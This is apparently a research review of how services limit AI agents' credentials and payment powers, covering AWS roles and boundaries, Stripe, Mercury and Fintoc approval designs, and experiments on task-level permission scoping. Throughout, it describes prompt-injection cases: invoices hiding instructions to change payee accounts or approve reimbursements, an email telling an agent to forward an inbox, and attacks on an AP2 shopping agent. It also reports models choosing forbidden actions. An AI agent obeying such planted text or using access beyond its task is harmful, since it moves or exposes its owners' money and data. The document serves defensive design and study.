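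Passing a role is harder to spot. Many AWS services run a customer's programs with permissions that the customer supplies by naming a role. AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* describes this for Lambda, a service that runs small programs called functions. When a developer asks Lambda to create a function and names a role, AWS checks that the developer may create functions and may pass that role. Whenever the function runs, it has the role's permissions, not the developer's.

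Suppose the firm keeps its payroll files on AWS and the bookkeeping job has no permission to read them. If the job can create and run functions and pass any role, it can write a function that reads the files and give the function a role that permits this. AWS gives a similar example of a user named Alice, who has no access to Amazon's file storage but can get a service to use it on her behalf. In the reach calculation, every role the job can pass counts as a key it can obtain, if some service will run the job's instructions with that role.

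AWS advises customers to list the roles that each user may pass, because a wildcard could cover every role in the account. The activity log has no entry for passing a role, so an investigator has to find the entry for the function's creation and see which role it lists.

### Permission boundaries

A *permission boundary* is a second policy that sets the most an identity can ever do. It grants nothing itself. If *I* is the set of operations that an identity's own policies allow and *B* is the set that its boundary allows, the identity's effective permissions are

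*I* ∩ *B*.

AWS illustrates this with a user, Shirley, whose boundary covers file storage, monitoring and virtual servers. An administrator then gives Shirley a policy that allows only the creation of users. The policy and the boundary have no permissions in common, so Shirley can do nothing. If the bookkeeping job's boundary omitted creating keys and passing roles, the job could do neither, even if somebody later attached a policy that allowed them.

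Boundaries also make it safer to delegate management. María's policy lets Zhang create users only with a particular boundary attached. When Zhang forgets to attach it, AWS rejects the request. Zhang then attaches the boundary and gives the new user, Nikhil, a policy with full rights to manage identities. Nikhil still can't create users or edit policies, because the boundary doesn't allow it. This works only because María also forbids Zhang to remove a boundary or edit the policy that defines it.

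AWS's *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries* applies the same condition to developers who create roles. A new role then can't exceed the boundary, however broad a policy the developer writes for it. Older roles may have no boundary, so a developer or job with permission to pass them could still gain too much access. AWS suggests putting the bounded roles under a common path and allowing people to pass only those.

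Unlike attenuation, this arrangement can let a user create an identity with permissions that the user lacks. Zhang can't read file storage but can create a user who can, because the boundary on new users allows it and the boundary on Zhang doesn't. AWS acknowledges that María "effectively trusts Zhang with access to Amazon S3", its file storage service. A job in Zhang's position could gain any permission that the boundary allows new users, in addition to its own.

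The boundary also has a gap. On AWS, a stored item can have its own policy listing who may use it. If the policy on a stored secret lists Nikhil, then Nikhil can read the secret unless the boundary explicitly denies that operation. Leaving secrets out of the boundary is not enough. For a role, leaving them out does block access granted to the role, but not access granted to one particular session of it. Protecting payment keys is the boundary's most important task, so a firm that keeps them on AWS should explicitly deny the job access to them.

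### The rules side by side

The table shows the rules for customers who use the credentials as the providers intend. "Not directly" means the service refuses the request, but the holder can get the same result another way.

| Service | Can a work key mint keys? | Can a management key do ordinary work? | Can a management key mint another? | Must a person be present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Not directly | Yes | No, once an Admin key exists |
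| Anthropic | No | Not with an Admin key; yes with an administrator's untied key | Not directly | Yes for API keys and `org:admin` rules; no for workspace-level rules |
| OpenRouter | No | Not directly | No documented way | Only for management keys |
| AWS | Only if a policy allows it | Only if a policy allows it | Only if a policy allows it | Not by default |

All three model providers prevent a properly made work key from creating new keys, which is the most important property for the bookkeeping job. They differ more in what happens after someone steals a management key. OpenRouter and Anthropic require a login at some point, which makes it harder for the thief to keep access, and the payments company Stripe adds a two-factor step for creating a key. A login protects less if the job can also control the owner's browser or read the owner's email.

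AWS can be at least as strict as the others, but the customer has to write the policies, so its documentation is the least informative about any particular account. The owner of a small firm may do better with a service that offers two or three fixed kinds of key than with one that allows almost any rule.

With any service, the firm can check part of the rule for itself by trying a few forbidden operations with the work key, such as inviting a user or creating a key, and confirming that the service refuses them. Each refusal shows only that the tested key cannot perform that operation. The firm should repeat the test after any change to the linked account's role or policies.

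## How services withhold or limit payment operations

A work key that cannot be used to create a stronger one is still dangerous if it allows payments. Some services give the job no payment operation. Others let it prepare a payment that a person must approve, and a few let it pay without approval within limits on amount, recipient and time. The examples come mainly from the documentation of Stripe; Fintoc, a Chilean company that offers bank payments to businesses; and Mercury, which provides US business accounts through partner banks. All three changed their rules for agents during 2026, so the date of each example matters.

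### No payment operation

The best argument for withholding payments entirely is that the protection doesn't depend on anyone acting correctly afterwards. If no operation on the key makes a payment or provides another key, the job cannot start a payment, even if the owner is asleep or careless and an attacker fully controls the model. The drawback is that every bill has to wait for a person to pay it.

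The European Union's second Payment Services Directive (2015) distinguishes two services that a company can offer for accounts held at a separate bank. An *account information service* shows customers the data from their accounts, while a *payment initiation service* starts a payment from an account at the customer's request. A company that offers only account information faces lighter entry conditions and may read only the accounts that the customer has designated. Under a supplementary regulation of 2018, the company identifies itself to the bank with a digital certificate that lists its permitted roles, so the bank's software can refuse a payment order from a company with only the information role.

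In Europe, the accounting service in the running example would need permission for both services, or to work with partners that have it. But the directive regulates companies that serve others, and it doesn't require the accounting service to offer its own customers the same choice.

Mercury's *Product Updates* (2026) announced the company's MCP server in March "with read-only access". Mercury has since added write tools, which mostly follow the approval design described below. Its in-app assistant, Command, remains read-only according to Sources' *Mercury put an AI agent on your money*, and a separate system that doesn't rely on a model's judgement handles anything that moves money.

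To withhold payment rights on Stripe, the account owner has to create a restricted key. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* explains that the ordinary secret key can do anything in the account. A restricted key is set to None, Read or Write for each kind of resource, with None as the default, and Write includes Read. Stripe recommends restricted keys especially for AI agents. When a key lacks a permission, the error message names the one to add.

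A Write setting doesn't limit the amount, so a key that can create a €5 payout can also create one for €50,000 if the balance covers it. Write can also combine operations that a careful owner would separate. In Stripe's *API permissions reference*, the permission `invoice_write` covers creating, finalising, sending, voiding and paying an invoice. Paying an invoice charges the saved card or account of the customer being billed. The bookkeeping job only needs to draft invoices, but this permission would also let it charge customers.

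Stripe's MCP server offers fewer operations than its main interface. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* lists operations for creating and finalising an invoice but not for paying one. From December 2026 the server also refuses full-access secret keys and accepts only OAuth connections and keys that the owner has tagged for agents. The shorter list doesn't restrict a job or thief that sends the agent key directly to the main interface, where the key's own permissions apply.

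The list of operations that a service makes available can grow quickly, as Fintoc's did. The July 2026 version of Fintoc's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* listed 19 tools for the firm's data. Fifteen could only read data, and the other four could create account numbers, customers and refunds, or cancel refunds. By November, Fintoc had replaced them with a few general tools that reach a longer list of operations, including creating and finalising invoices and setting up subscriptions.

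The November documentation also lists actions that agents deliberately have no tool for: paying an invoice, cancelling a subscription, detaching a subscription's payment method, changing a user's role and removing a user. Fintoc makes an exception for refunds because the money goes back to the customer who paid, and the firm can cancel a pending refund. This argument is reasonable for mistakes that somebody notices quickly, but weaker when the customer is the attacker.

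Some of the new operations belong on a management key. Separate scopes let the agent invite users with a predefined role, add a range of internet addresses to the organisation's permitted list, and create webhooks, which are addresses that receive automatic notifications of account events. An attacker who manipulates a job with all three scopes could invite themselves, admit their own network and keep receiving notifications about the firm's payments after the job ends. If one of the predefined roles can make payments, the attacker could gain that ability through the invitation, even though Fintoc withheld it from the agent. The owner can leave these scopes out on the consent screen, which offers only permissions that the owner's role includes.

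### A payment that a person approves

When a payment needs a person's approval, the job still reads the invoice, finds the supplier and fills in the amount and due date, which takes most of the time. The person then judges whether the payment makes sense, a check that a credential's scope cannot provide. If nobody responds, the payment is not sent.

Mercury listed 33 write tools in November 2026. Two of them prepare payments, one to outside recipients and one between the firm's own accounts. Both only create a request, which someone must then review and approve in Mercury. Even if the firm's own policy doesn't require approval, the requester must still approve the payment there, and typing "yes" in the chat doesn't count. The tools can't create recipients, so a hidden instruction in an invoice can produce a request to pay a supplier only if that supplier is already set up as a recipient.

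Mercury also did not automatically give existing read-only connections the new abilities. The owner has to reauthorise the connection and review the write permissions. But these protections apply to the MCP server. In June 2026, the index of Mercury's wider developer API listed operations for sending money, which Mercury may process immediately, and editing a recipient. A firm that gives its job a token for that API needs to check the token's scopes separately.

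Employee expenses are an exception to Mercury's approval rule. An agent can approve a reimbursement claim, and Mercury then pays it without further approval in a batch at 1:49 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays. The scope `reimbursements:manage` covers both submitting and approving claims, so a firm that wants its agent only to submit them must connect it through a user who lacks permission to approve. Otherwise, a dishonest employee could hide an instruction to approve a claim in its notes and have the money within a day or so. Mercury's *Security best practices* acknowledges this risk and advises customers to grant the scope only to software they trust to approve claims.

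Stripe attaches approval to the key. Stripe's *API keys* explains that a key tagged for agents has the same kinds of permission as any restricted key, and that approval rules also apply to it automatically. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* lists six default rules. They cover creating refunds and payouts, starting outbound payments and transfers, converting currency, and cancelling subscriptions. When the job attempts one of these actions, the following happens:

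1. Stripe stops the action, returns the error `approval_required` and opens a request for review.
2. A designated reviewer approves or denies the request. Users can't approve their own requests, but a firm with one person can still use the rules, because Stripe treats the agent's key as a separate requester.
3. If the reviewer approves, Stripe completes the action itself. If nobody responds within 14 days, the request expires.

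The procedure is slightly different when a model connects through OAuth as a particular user. The user opens a link and approves the action, Stripe issues an approval token, and the user tells the model to try again. With OAuth, the request expires after 24 hours. The key-based procedure is easier for the bookkeeping job, since the owner can approve the request in the morning and the job doesn't need to run again.

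The owner should check the active rules before relying on them. *API keys* describes the default rules as covering account configuration changes, but none of the six rules in the approvals guide does. The owner can add rules for changes to bank accounts and invitations to administrators. An administrator can also delete the default rules, although Stripe allows a rule that requires approval for changes to the rules.

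Fintoc's server asks for confirmation through a form in the customer's software. An agent can request one approval for up to 50 calls to the same operation. The person sees every call in the request, and each approved call can run at most once, with exactly the values shown. The approval expires after 15 minutes. Tying consent to exact values has a precedent in the same European rules, which require the authentication code for most online payments to be specific to the amount and payee and to become invalid if either changes.

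On software that doesn't support these forms, though, the agent runs its writes, including refunds, without approval. The bookkeeping job's software may well lack form support, and a thief who copied the token could choose software without it. Fintoc's approval therefore protects an attentive user in a chat window much better than it protects an unattended job. Mercury and Stripe keep the decision on their own side, so replacing the customer's software doesn't remove it.

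Approval also depends on how carefully the reviewer checks the request. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* says the main risk is that users who are too trusting will approve malicious or destructive actions without checking them properly. Asking a reviewer to approve fifty entries in one form makes this more likely. Stripe lets an agent attach a justification to its request, so an attacker who manipulates the job can use it to give the reviewer a convincing argument. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* describes a refund agent that reads a customer's email, compares it with the firm's refund policy and asks a person before refunding. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary of the email learns little about whether the customer is honest. The order record is better evidence because the customer didn't write it.

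### Authority limited by amount, recipient and time

Limited authority suits payments that are small, regular and urgent enough that waiting for a person to approve them would do more harm than good. The owner decides once which losses are tolerable, and the service enforces that limit at all hours. Unlike human approval, the limit doesn't become weaker as the number of payments grows and the reviewer gets tired.

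Ordinary OAuth scopes are poorly suited to such limits. OAuth doesn't define any parts within a scope such as `payments:create` for an amount or a recipient. A service could invent a label like `pay-45-eur-merchant-a`, but it would need a private convention for reading it, and a scope can't even contain a space. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), also known as RFC 9396, uses permission to transfer 45 euros to a merchant as its example of what scopes cannot specify. It adds structured details to the request for a token. Adapted to that sum, its payment example looks roughly like this:

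```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate", "status", "cancel"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "45.00"},
  "creditorName": "Merchant A",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "DE02100100109307118603"}
}
```

The login server can show these details to the owner and issue a token tied to them. The payment service compares each request with those details and refuses a transfer of €450 or one to a different account. The standard leaves the exact meaning of such fields to the service, including whether the token works once or repeatedly. A token that works repeatedly would allow ten payments of €45, because each one matches the details.

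Stripe has built something similar for purchases by agents. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Stripe — Giving agents the ability to pay* (2026), an agent submits a spend request that names the merchant, the merchant's web address, the amount and the reason. In the example, the agent requests $35 to buy a skin serum as a gift. The agent receives a payment credential only after the user approves the request in the app of Link, Stripe's digital wallet. Until then, the agent has no payment credential that an attacker could trick it into using or steal from its files.

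An owner who doesn't want to approve every payment can set a threshold. Stripe's approval rules accept conditions on the amount and on the number of requests within a period. Suppose the owner changes the default rule so that refunds need approval only above €100, or after the third refund in a day. If *a* is the largest amount that needs no approval, *n* the number allowed per day and *d* the number of days before somebody notices a problem, the loss is at most

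*a* × *n* × *d*.

Over a three-day weekend this comes to €100 × 3 × 3 = €900. This limit depends on the rule's conditions being joined with "or". Stripe also lets the owner join them with "and", but then a refund needs approval only if it is both large and the fourth that day, so a single refund of €50,000 would go through without approval. A second rule can't fix this, because Stripe applies only one active rule to an action.

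European regulators have accepted the same kind of trade-off. The 2018 regulation lets banks skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30, as long as the total or number of such payments since the last authentication stays within a limit. Banks can also skip it for payees on a customer's trusted list, but adding a payee to the list requires strong authentication. Otherwise, an attacker could add an account and then pay it.

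The *Agent Payments Protocol* (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, replaces the token with signed statements called *mandates*. In the version published then, a user who is present reviews a basket that the merchant has signed, then signs a *cart mandate* for those goods at that price. A user who will be absent signs an *intent mandate* in advance, which sets conditions such as permitted merchants and an expiry time. A *payment mandate* tells the card network or bank that an agent was involved. The signatures let each party verify what the user agreed to, because any later change to the basket or the conditions invalidates them.

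A user can sign a valid mandate for a bad purchase if someone has manipulated the agent. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi and Zhu (2026) used simple prompts to attack a working AP2 shopping agent that they had built with Google's development kit and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One attack injected text that changed how the agent ranked products, and another made it reveal sensitive user data. A better signature scheme wouldn't have stopped either attack, because the manipulation happened before the user signed or outside the payment altogether, so neither attack had to forge a mandate. The experiment tested only one demonstration agent with a 2025 model, so it is weak evidence of how often the same text would work on newer agents.

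Another weakness of intent mandates is that they include a description of the purchase in ordinary language, which the agent writes and the user confirms. Software can compare a merchant's name with a list, but a person or, more likely, another model has to interpret a phrase like "a reasonably priced replacement".

### The designs applied to the bookkeeping job

Suppose one night's post contains a supplier's invoice for €480 and an overdue electricity bill for €140. The table shows what happens under each design.

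| Design | Overnight | Worst payment a manipulated job can start | Work left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment operation | The job records both bills | None | Enter and send every payment |
| Approval by a person | The job prepares both payments | None until the owner approves a false request | Check each request against the invoice |
| Limited authority | The job pays the electricity bill and leaves the other | The full limit, to a permitted recipient | Keep the limits and the recipient list up to date |

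For a firm with a few dozen bills a month, having a person approve each payment probably offers the best balance. It saves staff the typing, and they can still check each bill carefully. If a firm makes thousands of small refunds, its staff would soon approve them by reflex, so a strict limit on each refund and on the daily total may protect it better.

The electricity bill is the best candidate for limited payment authority because the recipient never changes and the amount varies little. If the electricity company were the only permitted recipient, an attacker would have almost nothing to gain, though they could still overpay the bill. The owner could also set up a direct debit with the company and keep the model out of the payment entirely. Many jobs that seem to need payment rights have a similar, older solution.

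A firm can also use both designs. Its work key could allow the AI-driven job to request payments but not make them, while a separate program without a language model pays the electricity company, up to a fixed limit. A manipulated model could then affect the electricity payments only if it could change that program or its settings.

### Money that moves without a payment operation

An owner who withholds every operation with "pay" or "transfer" in its name can still lose money through operations that look like bookkeeping or customer service.

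**Refunds.** Services often group refunds with sales because a refund undoes a sale. Stripe's `charge_write` permission, for example, covers both collecting money from a customer's card and updating or cancelling a refund. A refund normally can't exceed the original payment, and the money returns to whoever paid. These limits prevent a stranger from emptying the account, but a customer could still keep the goods and get the money back. A manipulated or confused job could also refund every recent sale, and the firm would then have to ask those customers to pay again.

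**Edited payee details.** An attacker who can't get the job to send money can still get it to change the account details a person will use for a payment. The hidden instruction in the invoice on Klerk.ru was meant to do this. Mercury's MCP tools don't create recipients. Stripe's MCP server has a tool that does, and it doesn't require human confirmation, although sending money does. Stripe's *Treasury for agents* lists a separate permission for setting up recipients, Recipient Configuration, which the owner can withhold. If the job has that permission, it can register the attacker's account under a familiar supplier's name. The owner may later approve a payment to that name without noticing the new account number.

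A bill can show a false amount as well as a false account. Mercury's bookkeeping tools can create a supplier bill and post it to the ledger immediately. No money moves, but an owner who trusts the ledger may later pay the bill.

Banks catch some of these cases. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer and warn the payer of a mismatch. An attacker can still open an account in the name of a similar-sounding company. Phoning the supplier on a number from a previous invoice protects better, provided the job couldn't also change that number.

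**Account numbers used elsewhere.** Read access alone can enable payment fraud. Mercury warns that read access includes balances, full transaction histories, card information, and recipients' routing and account numbers. Its requirement to approve payments doesn't prevent disclosure of this data. In many countries, a company can collect money by direct debit from an account whose number it knows, using a signed authorisation that the bank may not check in advance. A fraudster who gets the firm's or a supplier's account number from a draft invoice can forge that authorisation. The victim can dispute the debit, but only after noticing it. The debit doesn't use the firm's key, so no setting on the key can stop it. Only narrower read access would have kept the number out of the draft.

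The same details make other frauds more convincing. Someone who knows that the firm paid a supplier €4,200 on 3 November can write a plausible letter about the December invoice.

**Metered charges.** Many services bill by use, so an ordinary request can commit the account holder to pay. The bookkeeping job's key for its model provider can create such charges. If a prompt costs five cents and the job mistakenly repeats it 20,000 times overnight, the firm owes €1,000, although none of the requests was a payment request. A thief can also run up charges with the key, and someone stole such a key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Charges can also fall on the firm's customers. Stripe's `billing_meter_event_write` permission allows a job to report how much of a metered product each customer has used, and a job that reports the same usage twice inflates the customer's next bill.

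By a strict definition, every metered request is a payment operation, so the job could not run if its owner withheld them all. The owner can instead set a spending limit, such as the one OpenRouter allows on each key. The limit has to be high enough for the busiest night of the year, because a job that reaches it partway through leaves the remaining invoices unrecorded. On quieter nights, someone who steals the key can spend the part of the limit that the job doesn't use.

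## Experiments on removing permissions a task does not need

A service's documentation lists the permissions that an owner can withhold from a job. Experiments are needed to measure how much danger this removes and how much legitimate work it stops. Researchers have mostly studied *task-level scoping*, which grants permissions separately for each task rather than once for a role or account. This follows the principle of least privilege more closely than the work key does, but it is harder to get right. The experiments below all use invented tasks because companies rarely publish what their staff ask agents to do.

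### Role limits and a per-task classifier

Noyan, whose design has trusted software outside the agent choose its permissions, measured how much that software would remove. The test uses 600 office requests at a fictional company with six departments, which Noyan had released with an earlier workshop paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. Each request has a label listing the permissions it needs. There are 15 in total, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The four riskiest count 3 points each, eight others count 2 and the remaining three count 1. An agent with all of them therefore has

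4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31 points.

The role limit is a fixed list of permissions for each department. The classifier is RoBERTa-large, a small language model. Noyan trained it on 500 of the requests to predict from a request's wording which permissions are necessary. In the combined system, the agent gets a permission only if both the role limit and the classifier allow it. The table shows the averages for the other 100 requests.

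| Method | Points removed, out of 31 | Share removed | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role limit | 8.65 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |

The role limit leaves 31 − 8.65 = 22.35 points, because a department's list has to cover everything its staff might ask for. Adding the classifier removes another 17.5 points, or 78% of the remainder, but it also breaks many more tasks. If an office gave such an agent 20 tasks a day, four or five would fail or wait for somebody to grant the missing permission.

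Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for using the classifier to block access in a real company. It had to deny a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and its precision had to be at least 0.90, meaning that on average at least 90% of the permissions it granted were necessary. None of the settings met both conditions. The recommended setting reached a precision of 0.915 but far exceeded the limit on denials. A stricter setting raised precision to 0.941 and denied a needed permission in 27% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan gave six examples, denied one in only 11% of tasks at its standard setting, with a precision of 0.842.

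Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to coarse permissions. Reading a database counts as one permission whether the database contains product descriptions or salaries, and this permission alone accounts for 34% of the risk-weighted excess that the classifier grants. The service would have to split the permission to fix this; a better classifier would not help. Similarly, Stripe would have to split `invoice_write` before an owner could allow drafting without charging.

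### Wrong removals, poisoned descriptions and the missing agent

The 84.4% includes every permission that the system removed, whether or not the task needed it. A system that removed all 15 permissions would score 100% and break every task. For example, in Noyan's figures, adding the role limit to the classifier raises the average removal by 0.04 points, or about 4 points over the 100 tasks. All of this gain comes from two tasks that each lost a permission they needed.

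Another of Noyan's measures counts only the unnecessary permissions that remain. At the recommended setting, these average 0.53 points per task, out of the roughly 4.9 points that the classifier grants. Most of the remaining exposure therefore comes from permissions the task needs, which better prediction can't remove.

The classifier also relies on an honest task description. It reads the description before the agent opens any documents, so a hidden line in an invoice can't influence it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) also sets programming agents' maximum permissions before any project files or tool results are available. But people paste emails into their requests, and a supplier's email could contain a false statement that the task also requires database access and external email. The classifier might then grant both. All 600 of Noyan's requests are legitimate, so the results can't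 show how often such a statement would succeed.

Noyan compared lists of permissions and didn't run an agent. A live agent might complete some of the 23 tasks by another route, waste an hour trying, or ask a person for wider access and get it. Nobody attacked the system either, so the removed points measure opportunities for harm, not how many attacks would have failed.

### Choosing tools before reading untrusted text

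*AgentDojo* (2024), an earlier paper by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, did test agents under attack. It introduced a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and messaging software, and combined them with attack texts to make 629 test cases. One defence it tested was a *tool filter*. Before the model reads any outside data, it lists the tools the task needs, and the software removes the rest. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded in 47.7% of cases without a defence and in 7.5% with the filter.

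The filter worked well because many of the users' tasks only required reading, whereas the attacks required sending or changing something. In 17% of cases, though, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. For example, a malicious invoice could cause the bookkeeping job to record a false expense, because the job needs to write to the ledger anyway. The filter also fails if the model can't list the tools in advance. Debenedetti and colleagues add that an agent with several tasks in one conversation could follow an injected instruction to wait for a task that provides the tools the attack needs.

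Later work supported restricting tools but improved on the filter. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, retested the filter and found that it blocked more legitimate work and let more attacks through than their own system, because it could only allow or remove a tool entirely. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, kept all read-only tools available but offered tools that change something only at the steps that required them. A second model reviewed each call to those tools. Their agent completed more tasks than an unprotected one, and a smaller share of attacks succeeded against it than against the other defences compared. But they took the figures for several competing systems from those systems' own papers, so the ranking is less reliable than one from a test under identical conditions.

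The original attack is also much less effective against newer models. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that two models from 2026, without any defence, resisted it in all 20 banking cases tested. In that test, a strict list of permitted payees had no successful attacks to prevent, and it reduced completed tasks from 100% to 80% by blocking a legitimate payment to a new payee. *AutoDojo* (2026) found similar resistance in another recent model, but attacks that a program generated for each case succeeded more often than the fixed text. The percentages from 2024 are therefore poor estimates of today's risk, and a low success rate for one well-known attack is weak evidence of safety against new ones.

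### Rules that can change during a task

Shi and colleagues give an example of a task whose required permissions can't be fully listed at the start. A user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The agent doesn't know until it opens the email that it has to summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack. One of those messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox. Both the legitimate request that requires more access and the malicious one reach the agent as text in an email.

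Progent deals with this as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules that specify the permitted tools and arguments.
2. Before each call, an ordinary program compares it with the rules and blocks anything they don't allow.
3. After each result, the language model may propose new rules.
4. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, determines whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. If not, Progent applies them immediately. Otherwise, they need approval.

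With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On Agent Security Bench, another collection of simulated attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there involved a malicious tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one.

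For these headline results, Shi and colleagues approved every proposed expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check couldn't stop anything under that setting, so the low rates also depended on the language model rarely writing a rule that favoured the attacker. When the researchers added text asking the model to widen the rules, attacks succeeded only slightly more often. Denying every expansion protected better than approving them all. Having a person review the rules reduced successful attacks to zero, but the reviewer in this test was security-conscious and would never have allowed payments to unrestricted recipients.

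Only 6% of the proposed changes on AgentDojo widened the rules, so a user at a desk would see few requests for approval. The bookkeeping job runs when nobody is there to answer, so its owner would have to automatically deny any change that widens the rules. That setting is like a work key with an extra list of rules for each night, and a task like the one in Alice's email would stop after the first step.

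### Calculating scopes from a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) selects permissions from the OAuth scopes that services already publish, rather than having a language model choose them. The agent first submits a plan listing its intended calls. MiniScope calculates the least permissive set of scopes that covers the plan, asks the user to approve any new ones, and blocks every call outside the approved scopes. The agent never holds the user's real credential.

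The calculation is necessary because several scopes may allow the same operation. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 operations. Let *x*ₛ be 1 if MiniScope selects scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *c*ₛ be the number of operations that the scope allows. MiniScope minimises

Σₛ *c*ₛ*x*ₛ,

on the condition that at least one selected scope allows each planned call. Suppose a plan has two calls. One scope covers the first call and allows four operations, another covers the second and also allows four, and a third scope covers both calls and allows five. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call gives a total cost of 8, while the third scope alone costs 5.

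This cost treats all operations as equally dangerous. A scope that only allows sending money would cost 1, less than a scope for reading two kinds of record. Owners can substitute their own costs, and the result then depends on them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best set is unique. Two sets with the same cost may expose quite different data.

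Zhu and colleagues tested the method on the scopes of ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, using requests written by a language model. They also gave five language models the plans and the services' scope lists, and asked for the smallest set of scopes each plan needed. Commercial models such as GPT-5 found it in 70–83% of cases, and two open models in 20–34%. When the commercial models were wrong, they usually granted too much. This task was easier than predicting permissions from a user's request, because the models had a finished plan to work from.

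The same calculation showed excess permissions in six of the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered for outside services in 2025. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as read-only, but its scopes allowed 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions included changing and deleting emails, which users could not tell from the list of tools.

MiniScope added only 1–6% to running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests needed the user's confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how many attacks succeed. If an injected instruction adds a deletion to the plan, MiniScope asks the user for permission to delete, and the user has to notice that the request is strange. The system isn't designed to stop a misleading call within a scope the user has already approved.

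### Separating permissions by source

In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) address some of those misleading calls with the IntentCap system. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in a particular GitHub repository. Hidden text in one PDF names the attacker's repository. The agent needs permission to create the report, so removing the tool that creates it would break the task.

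IntentCap divides the details of each action among four sources: the user's request, the workflow's instructions, the tool's definition and the data the agent encounters while working. In the example, only the user's request may determine the repository, while the PDFs may supply the contents of the tables. A language model uses this division to propose a short-lived permission. A conventional program then checks that each detail comes from the right source and that the permission stays within what the user authorised. The attacker's repository appears only in a PDF, so the program refuses the call.

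The researchers replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe action. In a separate test of ordinary work, its permissions covered all 3,813 legitimate actions. When the researchers treated the four sources as one trusted source, the program accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 actions it should have refused, or 94%. This is good evidence that keeping the sources separate matters. But the researchers call the evaluation preliminary. They have left attacks on a complete running system and attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

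For the bookkeeping job, such a rule could let the job take an amount and a description from an invoice, but not use the invoice to decide which supplier's record to change. Confirming that amounts and recipients are correct requires other checks.

### Predicting what a task will need

These systems are meant to address a serious objection to least privilege for agents, that nobody knows in advance what an agent will need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that general-purpose agents receive varied requests in ordinary language, choose tools as they work and combine several systems. It also cites a test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases, so observing which tools an agent uses is a poor way to determine what it needs.

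Noyan replies that agents are easier to restrict than employees in one respect. Changing an employee's permissions for every task would take too much of other people's time. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can predict the permissions it needs in well under a second.

*CAPMAS* (2026) tested this reply on a larger scale. The researchers trained a model to match users' requests with 1,217 tools, treating access to each tool as a separate permission. No request needed more than three permissions. The researchers varied the maximum number the model could grant.

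| Maximum granted | Requests that got everything they needed | Share of granted permissions that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 75.6% |
| 20 | 93.9% | 86.9% |
| 60 | 96.9% | 95.4% |

The model had trained on the descriptions of all these tools. For tools that were new to it, a maximum of 10 included every permission the task needed in only 83.5% of cases. A general-purpose language model, gpt-oss-120b, did much worse when the researchers asked it to choose from the descriptions. It found everything the task needed in 37.4% of cases and nothing the task needed in 53.0%.

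These results partly support Noyan's reply. Even with a maximum of 60, the model withheld about 97% of the permissions that a request didn't need, which is much better than granting everything. But about 3% of requests still failed, and each successful one received dozens of permissions it didn't need. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody can predict the maximum that a system of several agents will need. And nobody could have found the instructions in Alice's email by reading the original request, because it didn't contain them.

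The objection is strongest for open-ended assistants. *AutoDojo* found that attacks generally succeed more often when users leave more of the task for the agent to decide, and those are also the tasks whose permissions are hardest to predict. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging these systems by wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as by attacks prevented. By that standard, predicting permissions is useful when somebody can correct a refusal within minutes, but much less useful for unattended work.

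### Excluding management and payment operations in advance

The work key's permissions are easier to decide. The bookkeeping firm's owner can rule out management and payment operations once, without predicting what tonight's invoices will require, and no text in a task description can change that decision. The owner also knows in advance that the job will fail at any task that requires one of these operations.

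*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) comes closest to testing fixed permissions with live models. It has 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. For each one, Hagverdiyev wrote a list of permitted actions and the items they could affect. Five small models with three to eight billion parameters read material that contained an attack, and each chose its next action. Hagverdiyev then sent that same action to the service under four conditions, so that chance differences in the model's choices would not affect the comparison. One condition used a broad token. The other three enforced the list, using a restricted token alone, a restricted token that works only with a matching cryptographic key, or a separate program that checks each request.

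The models chose a forbidden action 2,054 times in 6,374 valid decisions. With the broad token, 1,649 of these actions succeeded, and the rate of harmful actions ranged from 8.9% to 37.8% across the five models. None succeeded under any of the three restricted conditions. The service accepted all 2,463 permitted requests.

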